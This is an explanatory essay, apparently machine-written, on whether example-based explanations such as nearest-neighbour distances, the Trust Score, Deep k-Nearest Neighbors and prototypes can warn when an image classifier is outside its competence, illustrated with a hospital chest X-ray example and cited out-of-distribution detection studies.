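# Can example-based explanations reveal when a model is outside its competence?

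## What it means for a model to be outside its competence

An example-based explanation explains a model's prediction with particular cases, usually from its training data. For instance, a doctor might see a program's reading of a chest X-ray alongside the three most similar training X-rays. Designers mostly offer such explanations to help people understand or check a prediction, but the examples might also serve as a warning. If even the most similar training cases are poor matches, the model may not have learned to handle the new case, and its answer deserves less trust. How well this works depends a lot on what it means for a model to be outside its competence.

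Suppose a hospital trains a classifier (a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list) on its own chest X-rays. The two labels are lung opacity, a hazy patch in the lung, and pleural effusion, fluid around the lung. The classifier then receives three scans. The first comes from a newly installed machine with poorer contrast than the old one. The second shows a collapsed lung, for which the classifier has no label. The third is an ordinary scan, from the old machine and a typical patient, but the classifier mistakes a faint effusion for an opacity.

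A model's competence is the range of inputs on which its error rate is acceptable for its intended use. An error rate that is fine for sorting a waiting list may be far too high for sending patients home. Because competence applies to ranges of inputs and not to single predictions, the misread ordinary scan is inside the classifier's competence, provided that the classifier misreads few enough scans of that kind. The collapsed lung is outside, because every available answer is wrong. The new-machine scan could be inside or outside, and finding out requires measuring the error rate on scans from that machine.

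*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) makes competence measurable. It gives each input an "incompetence score" and defines the competence region as all inputs that score below a threshold. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on art, photos and sketches, then applied it to cartoons. Raising the threshold let the classifier handle a larger share of the cartoons, so a user could trade that share against accuracy.

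### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Inputs from the same source or population as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The new machine produces a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a change in $p(x)$ but not in $p(y|x)$ between training and use, where $x$ is the image and $y$ its label. The collapsed lung is a semantic shift, because its correct label is not among those the model can give.

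This division doesn't suit medical images well. A CT slice of a patient with lung opacity still has the correct label "lung opacity", so by the definition it is only a covariate shift, like a low-contrast X-ray. But a classifier for X-rays has no real chance of classifying a CT slice correctly. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, therefore add a separate category, contextual shift, for the wrong imaging method or the wrong part of the body. They keep covariate shift for changes such as image quality, scan angle, hospital procedures or patient group, as when a model trained on adults' X-rays is given children's.

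Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which clearly do not. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier for apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near-OOD and a photo of a house number is far-OOD. They also object that "near" is misleading, because an ape of an unseen breed is even closer to the training data and most OOD studies leave such cases out.

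Anthony and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely define the boundary of a model's competence in advance without already having a perfect detector. They also found that an input's resemblance to the training data does not reliably make it harder to detect. In images of skin lesions, detectors tended to pick up red ink marks more easily than black ones, even though red ink looks more like the reddish lesions the classifier was trained on.

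### Familiar or unfamiliar, right or wrong

Whether an input is familiar and whether the prediction is right are separate facts, which gives four combinations.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary scan, read correctly | Ordinary scan, misread |
| **Unfamiliar input** | New-machine scan, read correctly | New-machine scan, misread; collapsed lung |

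OOD detection means picking out the bottom row. Failure detection means picking out the right-hand column, whatever the input's origin. A detector that did either job perfectly would catch the collapsed lung, but the two jobs conflict over the misread ordinary scan and over the new-machine scan that the classifier reads correctly. (In practice many papers use "OOD detection" more narrowly still. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), mainstream work looks for semantic shift.)

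Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the right-hand column matters more. They hold that a system should reject an input exactly when the deployed classifier would get it wrong, since rejecting shifted inputs that the classifier reads correctly wastes good predictions. A scan can therefore change columns when the hospital installs a better classifier, while its row stays fixed as long as the training data do. Jaeger and colleagues object that most OOD papers with a classification task say their purpose is to catch wrong predictions but grade detectors on whether they spot outliers, so a detector gets credit for accepting ordinary inputs that the classifier misreads.

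The bottom row has some merit too. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), who built the *OpenMIBOOD* medical imaging benchmarks, argue that spotting covariate shift can be critical in medicine, where training data are often too scarce for a model to generalize well. In one test, they withhold all brain scans made by one model of scanner, then check whether detectors flag them. A hospital would presumably want to know about a new machine before the classifier makes errors on its scans. Strictly, though, neither job is the same as detecting when a model is outside its competence. If the classifier errs on 3% of new-machine scans and the hospital can accept that rate, those scans are OOD but still within the classifier's competence.

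The conflict also shows up in experiments. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven OOD detectors and found that none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on the same 100 classes of photos, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as foreign but worse at flagging its own mistakes on photos. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, and accepting a prediction only if it passes both. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares unfamiliar scenes where a robot succeeds with familiar scenes where it fails, to check whether a score tracks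 failure or just novelty.

### Embeddings, examples and softmax confidence

Comparing two X-rays pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge their similarity, because shifting an image slightly can change every pixel. Programs instead measure the distance between the images' embeddings, which come from a neural network. The network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list. An image's embedding is the list at a chosen layer, often the last one before the labels.

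Training pushes a network to separate only the classes its labels distinguish. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped heavily, and a distance-based detector did barely better than guessing.

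Example-based explanations come in several formats, which the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) catalogues. Three families matter here:

- Nearest examples are the known cases closest to the new input, typically by distance between embeddings.
- Prototypes are stored or learned representative cases, or parts of cases, to which a program compares new inputs.
- Training-data attribution estimates how much each training item contributed to a given output, for example with influence functions, which approximate how the output would change if one item had slightly more weight.

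Each family of example-based explanations can provide a number as well as examples to inspect: the distance to the nearest example, how badly the best prototype fits, or how the contributions are spread over the training items.

Any such number has a cheap rival. A classifier's last layer gives each label $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

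Softmax confidence is the probability of the label that the classifier chooses. With two labels, raw scores of 3 and 1 give a confidence of 88%, and scores of 6 and 2 give 98%. The probabilities always sum to 1 across the available labels, so none is left for "neither". If the only labels are opacity and effusion, the classifier must give a collapsed lung one of them, and may well do so with 98% confidence.

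Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on wrong predictions and on inputs unlike the training data than on correct predictions, so it can still help rank cases by risk.

### Scoring a warning

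The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Ties count as half (*In or Out?*, 2023). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Here are five invented scans from the hospital. The warning score is the distance to the nearest training X-ray, in arbitrary units.

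| Scan | Familiar? | Prediction | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | Yes | Right | 0.2 |
| B: ordinary | Yes | Wrong | 0.3 |
| C: new machine | No | Right | 0.6 |
| D: new machine | No | Wrong | 0.5 |
| E: collapsed lung | No | Wrong | 0.9 |

For OOD detection, the bad cases are C, D and E and the good cases are A and B, which makes six pairs of one bad case and one good case. The bad case has the higher score in all six, so the AUROC is 6/6 = 1.

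For failure detection, the bad cases are B, D and E, and the good ones are A and C. All three bad cases rank above A, but only E ranks above C, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. (If D had also scored 0.6, its tie with C would add half a pair and raise the AUROC to 0.75.) Only the definition of "bad" has changed from the earlier calculation, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

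AUROC depends only on how a score ranks cases, so a score can have a high AUROC even when its values are misleading as probabilities. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, yet confidence still separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.93.

A detector needs a threshold to be used in practice, and AUROC does not supply one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of positive cases correctly, then measures the share of negative cases it misclassifies. Papers differ on which class is positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs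 wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ordinary inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

The difference is easy to miss because both papers report about 35% for plain softmax confidence with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. In Liang and colleagues' paper, this means the detector accepted about a third of the foreign images as ordinary, while in the other it means the detector flagged about a third of the ordinary images as foreign, which is a very different problem for a hospital. The confusion persists. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows Liang and colleagues' convention, while *OpenMIBOOD* calls OOD inputs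 positive but still fixes the 95% on ordinary data.

A more practical measure is selective risk, the error rate among the predictions kept. It goes with coverage, the share of cases kept. With no alarm, the classifier gets three of the five invented scans wrong, an error rate of 60%. Withholding E, the scan with the highest score, leaves two errors in four, or 50%. Withholding C as well leaves two errors in three, or 67%, which is worse than having no alarm, because C is a strange scan that the classifier read correctly, while an ordinary scan that it misread is still kept. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging this error rate over all thresholds, and built a benchmark on that measure to test failure detection under several kinds of shift.

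### An alarm or a display

All of these measures apply to a score computed from the examples, but examples can also be shown to a person. In an automatic alarm, software computes the score and holds back the scan if it crosses a threshold, without anyone having to look at the examples. In a display, a radiologist sees the examples beside the scan and has to notice that something is wrong. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, describes displays that show several similar or typical cases along with the model's predictions for them.

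Success in one use doesn't carry over to the other. A search for the three nearest training X-rays always returns three X-rays, however far away they are. If the screen leaves out the distance, the radiologist may see three plausible-looking X-rays beside the collapsed lung, with no sign that they are far enough away to trigger an alarm. Conversely, a radiologist might notice that every neighbour is an adult and the patient is a child, while the distance looks ordinary because training didn't require the network to separate adults from children.

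Using examples as an alarm requires different evidence from displaying them to people. To test an alarm, evaluators need to score it on cases whose status they already know and report AUROC, error rates and their definition of "bad". To test a display, they need an experiment in which only some participants see the examples, and they need to count how many wrong predictions each group catches and how many correct ones it rejects.

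## Distance to the nearest training examples

The most direct way to get a warning from an example-based explanation is to measure how far away the examples are. Many methods do some version of this, and they share a recipe. For the hospital's X-ray classifier, it goes as follows:

1. Run every training X-ray through the network, and store its embedding and its label. These stored cases form the reference set.
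2. Run the new scan through the same network to get its embedding.
3. Find the $k$ stored embeddings closest to the new one. These are the scan's $k$ nearest neighbours.
4. Turn the neighbours into a score, using their distances, their labels or both.
5. Flag the scan if the score crosses a threshold.

A display of similar cases needs only the first three steps, so it returns $k$ X-rays even when none is a good match, and any warning has to come from step 4.

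The threshold should come from ordinary scans that the hospital held out of training. Training scans are unsuitable because each one is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. If the hospital holds out 1,000 scans and sets the threshold so that the 50 most distant fall beyond it, the alarm should go off for about 5% of ordinary scans. This procedure needs no examples of unfamiliar scans, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what those will look like. But it considers only how unusual a scan's distance is, not whether the classifier gets the scan wrong, so the error rate might start to climb well before or well after the threshold.

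### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour as the score:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, $z$ is the same embedding rescaled to length 1, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the rescaled training embeddings. The detector flags $x$ when $r_k(x)$ is too large. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first keeps a single unusual training image from making an unfamiliar input look familiar.

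There is a statistical rationale for this. Draw a ball around the new input that just reaches its $k$-th neighbour. The ball contains $k$ of the $n$ training items, so the density of training data around the input is roughly

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{k}{n \, v_m \, r_k(x)^m}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $v_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A large $r_k$ therefore means that training data are sparse there. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ matches the best possible detector based on such a density estimate, provided that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to land anywhere outside the dense regions. That is a big proviso, because it rules out unfamiliar inputs that land inside them.

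In the researchers' test on ImageNet (about a million photos in 1,000 classes), the rescaling cut the share of foreign images that the detector wrongly accepted by 61 percentage points. Ordinary images tend to have longer embeddings than foreign ones, so without rescaling, ordinary images can lie far from each other and be mistaken for foreign ones.

In the original tests, the detector accepted 95% of ordinary images. With a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, it also accepted an average of 31% of foreign images, against 58% for softmax confidence. On ImageNet the figures were 54% and 67%. The detector's ImageNet rate ranged from 12% for pictures of textures to 76% for one set of photos of places. Sun and colleagues also retrained the networks with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of same-class images together. This lowered the detector's averages to 11% on CIFAR-10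 and 38% on ImageNet.

The choice of $k$ seems to matter little. In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) averaged the distances to all $k$ neighbours and varied $k$ from 5 to 100 for two networks on six pairs of datasets. In ten of the twelve cases the AUROC changed by less than 0.01, and in the other two it fell by 0.04. The choice of network mattered more. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the AUROC was 0.80 with a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, and 0.96 with a Swin Transformer.

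The reference set can also be small. Sun and colleagues got nearly the same results on ImageNet with a random 1% of the training images, after scaling $k$ down from 1,000 to 10.

### The Trust Score

Plain distance ignores labels, so it can't reveal that a scan lies close to the training data but between two classes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares classes instead. Their method first cleans up each class by dropping a fraction of its training items, namely those in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers. It then computes

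$$\text{Trust Score}(x) = \frac{d(x, \text{nearest other class})}{d(x, \text{predicted class})}$$

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest remaining item. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer to the input than the one the classifier chose.

Here are three invented scans, with distances in arbitrary units:

| Scan | Distance to predicted class | Distance to nearest other class | Trust Score |
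|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Borderline | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Remote | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

(These would have to be unrescaled embeddings, since two embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.)

Suppose the hospital flags scans with Trust Scores below 2. This flags the borderline scan, which is almost as close to the other class as to the predicted one. It misses the remote scan, even though that scan is 15 times as far from the predicted class as the clear scan, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two distances and not on their size. If the hospital instead flags any scan more than 1.0 from the predicted class, it flags the remote scan but misses the borderline one. Flagging scans that meet either condition identifies both.

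The ratio does flag extremely remote inputs, because their scores are low enough to make them look ambiguous. The remote scan's closest match in the predicted class must be at least 6.0 from every item in the other class; otherwise the scan itself would be less than 9.0 from that class. If that gap is exactly 6.0, a scan 30 from the same match is at most 36 from the other class, so its Trust Score is at most 1.2. The ratio misses inputs that are remote compared with ordinary scans but not compared with the gaps between classes.

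Jiang and colleagues back the score with a theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable label for the input. Under assumptions about how the classes are laid out, and with enough data, a high Trust Score means that the real classifier probably agrees with the ideal one, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. Where classes overlap, even the ideal classifier makes mistakes, so the theorem covers wrong predictions only when they differ from the ideal classifier's. It doesn't help with the collapsed lung, which the ideal classifier would also get wrong.

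The Trust Score experiments tested failure detection on ordinary data, with no foreign inputs. On five small benchmark datasets, the Trust Score beat the model's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as the researchers trained a neural network to higher accuracy. On images, the Trust Score gave little or no improvement over confidence for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and the researchers call the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result". So the good results come mainly from data with few dimensions, while a hospital's X-rays have many.

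### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

A third approach drops distances from the score altogether and counts labels. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours at every layer of the network. If a network has four layers and $k$ is 75, each input gets 300 neighbours, some of which may be the same training item found at different layers. For each candidate label $j$, the method counts the neighbours that carry some other label:

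$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left| \{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \} \right|$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. The count $\alpha$ is called the nonconformity of the label. On its own, a count of 60 is hard to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use conformal prediction, a technique that converts a score into a rank among known cases. They compute the nonconformity of each item in a held-out calibration set, using its true label, and then ask what share of those items fit their labels no better than $x$ fits label $j$:

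$$p_j(x) = \frac{\left| \{ \alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j) \} \right|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of calibration counts. The prediction is the label with the highest $p_j$. That highest value is the prediction's credibility, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-highest value.

For instance, suppose that 240 of a scan's 300 neighbours are effusions and 60 are opacities. The nonconformity is 60 for "effusion" and 240 for "opacity". If 30 of 750 calibration scans have a nonconformity of at least 60, and none has 240 or more, then $p$ is 30/750 = 0.04 for "effusion" and 0 for "opacity". The method predicts an effusion with 100% confidence and 4% credibility. Effusion is the better of the two labels, but the training data support it less well than they support the labels of 96% of the calibration scans. Credibility is therefore more useful than confidence for detecting unfamiliar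 inputs.

Even so, credibility, like the Trust Score, can be high for an input far from all the training data, because it depends on which items are nearest and not on how near they are. If all 300 neighbours of the collapsed lung are effusions, its credibility is 100%, however distant they are. The method relies on strange inputs having neighbours with a mixture of labels at some layer.

In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, the nearest training examples often revealed when a classifier was outside its competence. For a classifier of handwritten digits, letters had an average credibility of 6% and an average softmax confidence of 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. For a classifier of house numbers, CIFAR-10 photos of animals and vehicles had a credibility of 15% and a softmax confidence of 52%. These comparisons probably make the method look better than it is,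 because credibility also varies widely on ordinary inputs, whereas softmax confidence is nearly always above 80% on them. A low average on foreign inputs is only useful if ordinary inputs score higher, so AUROC would have been a fairer comparison.

Papernot and McDaniel also used the neighbours as explanations. An ImageNet classifier labelled a photo of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air, which suggested that the ball had influenced the prediction. When the researchers cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket". This is useful for debugging, but they took the neighbours only from the predicted class, so the examples cannot show whether the nearest neighbours' labels disagree with the prediction, which is what credibility measures.

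They also hoped the method would resist adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. They tried an attack that pushes an image's first-layer embedding towards that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 20% of handwritten digits and 70% of house numbers, often by changing the image so much that a person would also read it differently.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a much stronger attack. A training example either counts as a neighbour or doesn't, so a small change to the image usually leaves the count unchanged and doesn't show an attacker which changes would help. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a smooth approximation, then adjusted the image step by step so that its neighbours would come from a wrong class. Changing each pixel by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1,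 cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.8% to 17.4%. The earlier attack with the same limit left it at 88.9%.

A credibility threshold of 0.1 rejected most of the altered images, but 28% still passed, and accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 91.2%. Some loss of accuracy is more or less unavoidable, because credibility is a rank among ordinary inputs and a threshold of 0.1 can be expected to reject up to about 10% of them. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence.

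### Nearest unlike neighbours

A more recent method turns the question around and asks how little the input would have to change to get a different label. An altered input that does get one is a counterfactual. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, start from the idea that unfamiliar inputs tend to land near the boundaries between classes, so that a small change is enough. Their score is

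$$S(x) = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{y \neq f(x)} \frac{\lVert c_y - z \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $f(x)$ is the predicted label, $z$ is the input's embedding (not rescaled this time), $c_y$ is the embedding of a counterfactual for class $y$, and $\mu$ is the average training embedding. A low score triggers the alarm. In the simplest version, $c_y$ is just the closest training item that gets the label $y$, known as a nearest unlike neighbour.

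This method flags an input when other classes are too close, whereas Sun and colleagues' method flags one when all the training data is too far away. An input far from all the training data would score near 1, because the distances in the numerator and denominator would be almost equal. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images averaged only 0.32 with nearest unlike neighbours, so such an input would pass easily. The method must therefore rely on most unfamiliar inputs landing between the classes rather than far outside them.

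The neighbours can also serve as an explanation. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and showed it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The display put the closest 3s next to the closest examples of other digits, with their distances, and the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. The Trust Score would be below 1 here, so it would have flagged this error too. Stoica and colleagues concede that they have only shown such explanations in case studies, so their practical value is hard to judge.

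*STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) also combines an alarm with a display, but in sequence. A statistical test first checks whether the new input's distances to the training data are larger than usual, so the threshold for flagging it is a significance level. If the test flags the input, the system shows a person the closest known cases and the features they share with it, and the person decides whether the alarm was right. The person at least knows before seeing the examples that they may be poor matches.

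### Recent benchmarks

Stoica and colleagues compared their score with eight others using OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks with shared code. The eight include the $k$-th-neighbour distance, but not the Trust Score or Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. Because they were promoting their own method, the comparison between the two older scores is perhaps more trustworthy than the comparisons with their own. The table gives AUROCs. The first three columns are averages over four foreign datasets each, and the last two are for individual datasets from the ImageNet-200 test.

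| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| $k$-th-neighbour distance | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Counterfactual distance (nearest unlike neighbours) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

(For $k$-th-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, the printed average is 0.89, but the four individual results average 0.93.)

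The $k$-th-neighbour distance still does respectably, beating softmax confidence by two to four points on average. In the last two columns, it works very well on pictures of textures, which look nothing like the training photos, but does worse than softmax confidence on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it lets through 74% of the SSB-hard images, against 66% for softmax confidence.

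The counterfactual score has a striking lead on CIFAR-100. Stoica and colleagues guess that this is because measuring the distance to 99 other classes gives a more accurate score than measuring it to nine. On SSB-hard, the counterfactual score barely improves on softmax confidence, so new inputs that are close to the training data remain hard for all three scores.

For a hospital, near-OOD inputs are the worrying case, because a disease the classifier has no label for may look a lot like one it was trained to recognize. Users will rarely give it an unrelated image, such as a picture of a brick wall.

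### Why unfamiliar inputs can have close neighbours

Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes that unfamiliar inputs land outside the dense regions. Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, argue that there is no good reason to expect this. Training encourages a network to learn a feature that would distinguish a new class only if the feature also helps separate the existing classes. Fur doesn't help a network separate cars from trucks, so the embedding of a dog depends on whatever car-like or truck-like features the dog has. If those features resemble a truck's, the dog's embedding lands among those of trucks. The distance between embeddings can therefore show whether an input produces unusual features, but it can't reliably show whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

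In the experiment, the network sorted its three classes with 95% accuracy, but the detector's AUROC for dogs was only 0.537 because dogs and cats overlapped. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the nearest class average and scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. Switching to a nearest-neighbour distance would probably not help much, because an embedding in the middle of the cats has cats as close neighbours.

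The problem also appears in networks trained on many more than three classes. Li and colleagues examined how much information about novelty was contained in the embeddings of four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network and each foreign dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ordinary and foreign embeddings to separate the two. Even with this advantage over a real detector, which never sees the foreign embeddings in advance, the oracle couldn't cleanly separate ordinary images from the harder foreign sets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those embeddings.

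"Irreducible" is a bit strong, because the oracle is linear and can only draw a flat boundary, while a threshold on neighbour distance can draw a curved one. In principle, a neighbour-based score could therefore separate some images that the oracle can't. But a real detector would have to do this without having seen the foreign data, and in Li and colleagues' comparison of twelve networks, the best of six real detectors always fell short of the oracle.

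Distance can also miss a novel input when the embedding captures what is new, because it adds up differences over all the dimensions, most of which have nothing to do with the novelty. Suppose the squared distances between ordinary scans and their neighbours range from 80 to 120 because of harmless differences in posture and build. If a new disease adds 10, all in a handful of dimensions, a scan that would otherwise have scored 95 scores 105, which is still within the ordinary range.

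Li and colleagues measured this loss by cheating in a controlled way. They used the foreign images to find the main directions in which the embeddings vary, kept only the number of directions that worked best, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. (The $k$-th-neighbour distance also sums over all dimensions, so it presumably suffers from the same problem, though perhaps not to the same degree.)

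Nobody can use this trick in practice, because the useful directions depend on what kind of input is new. The 32 directions that worked best for images of new classes made the detector worse at spotting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist dataset. A hospital would need to know which new disease to expect before it could choose the directions that detect it.

Distance clearly does work on textures, where almost any set of features will register a difference. And sometimes an unfamiliar input should have close neighbours. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately build networks to ignore harmless changes such as a shift in position. If scans from the hospital's new machine land among the old ones and the classifier reads them correctly, no warning is needed. The dogs do need a warning, since every one of them gets a wrong label, but the same overlap that causes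 the errors also keeps their distances small.

### Changing the embedding

If the embedding is the problem, one option is to train the network so that inputs which differ stay apart. Distance-preserving training does this by imposing bounds of the form

$$a \, d(x, x') \leq \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \leq b \, d(x, x')$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, where $d$ is a distance between the inputs themselves and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The lower bound stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same point, which is roughly what happened to the dogs and cats. The upper bound stops it from blowing small changes up into large ones.

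The weakness is the choice of distance $d$. If $d$ compares pixels, a photo of a dog may be no further from a photo of a cat than two photos of cats are from each other, and then the bounds don't force the dog's representation away from the cats'. The bounds rule out a total collapse, but they don't guarantee that the model preserves the differences people care about. The upper bound may also have drawbacks. Papernot and McDaniel, reviewing earlier attempts to limit how much each layer can stretch small changes, report that these either restricted training or brought only marginal gains in robustness.

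Supervised contrastive learning, which worked well for Sun and colleagues, does nearly the opposite. It pulls images of the same class closer together, which presumably leaves more empty space for foreign images to land in. But it still doesn't reward features that matter only for new classes. After contrastive training, Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector accepted 38% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with an average of 11% on the easier test sets.

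Another option is to use several layers, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does. Early layers respond to simple shapes and colours and still keep some information irrelevant to the labels, so a dog that ends up among the cats in the last layer may still look odd in an earlier one. Sitawarin and Wagner's attacks give this some support. In the last layer, almost all the neighbours of their altered digits came from the wrong class, but in the first layer the neighbours generally still came from the right one. The drawback is that early layers can have tens of thousands of dimensions, most of them presumably irrelevant to any given novelty. Jiang and colleagues compared a few of the later layers for the Trust Score on images and saw little difference.

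The most promising option for an alarm is probably to find the neighbours with a different network, such as a general-purpose encoder. This kind of encoder is trained on a broad collection of images to produce useful embeddings, often without labels, so it doesn't focus on a particular list of classes. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, tested this with six ImageNet classifiers. They embedded the ImageNet training photos with a separate encoder and accepted a classifier's prediction only if enough training photos lay within a set distance of the new image. They tuned both the number of photos and the distance on separate labelled images by checking where the classifier was right, which ties the threshold to the classifier's errors, unlike a threshold based on ordinary distances alone.

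They scored each encoder by how much accuracy rose as the rule rejected more images, on a scale from 0 (no gain) to 1 (the ideal). For a classifier with 70% accuracy on new photos of the ImageNet classes, the best encoder, with a score of 0.45, was a version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images. MobileNet-V2, which learned from ImageNet with labels, scored 0.19. Three versions of DINOv2's predecessor, which learned from the same ImageNet photos without labels, scored between 0.36 and 0.41. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that training on labels discards useful information, but MobileNet-V2 is also a small network of a different design, so the labels may not fully explain its lower score. Combining several encoders did worse than using the best one alone.

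Some of the problem remains even with a bigger encoder. When Li and colleagues ran their oracle on the largest DINOv2 model, it still had an error of more than 5% in telling ImageNet photos from photos of new classes. The actual detectors did considerably worse, again largely because of irrelevant features.

Using a separate encoder also changes what the examples mean. Neighbours in the classifier's own embedding are cases it processes similarly, so they give some evidence of how it reached its prediction. DINOv2 returns cases that are similar in its own embedding, and the classifier may be relying on entirely different features. Suppose the X-ray classifier has learned to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. Its own embedding would tend to return scans with the same tag, and an attentive radiologist might notice the pattern. A general-purpose encoder might instead return scans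 with similar-looking lungs, which would make the prediction look well founded and leave the tag unnoticed.

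## Prototypes as a measure of familiarity

A radiologist would be more likely to notice the hospital tag if they could look through everything the classifier compares a scan with. Thousands of training X-rays are too many to look through, but a few dozen prototypes are manageable. Some classifiers also base their predictions on the prototypes, so the examples the radiologist sees are part of the calculation.

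### How a part-prototype network classifies

The best-known classifier of this kind is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on photos of 200 bird species. Each of its prototypes represents part of an image, such as a sparrow's head. ProtoPNet classifies a photo in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the photo into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each patch of the photo.
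2. A prototype layer measures the distance from every patch to every prototype and converts it into a similarity.
3. For each prototype, the layer keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. The last layer multiplies these similarities by class weights and adds them up. This gives each class a raw score, which softmax turns into a probability.

The similarity to prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

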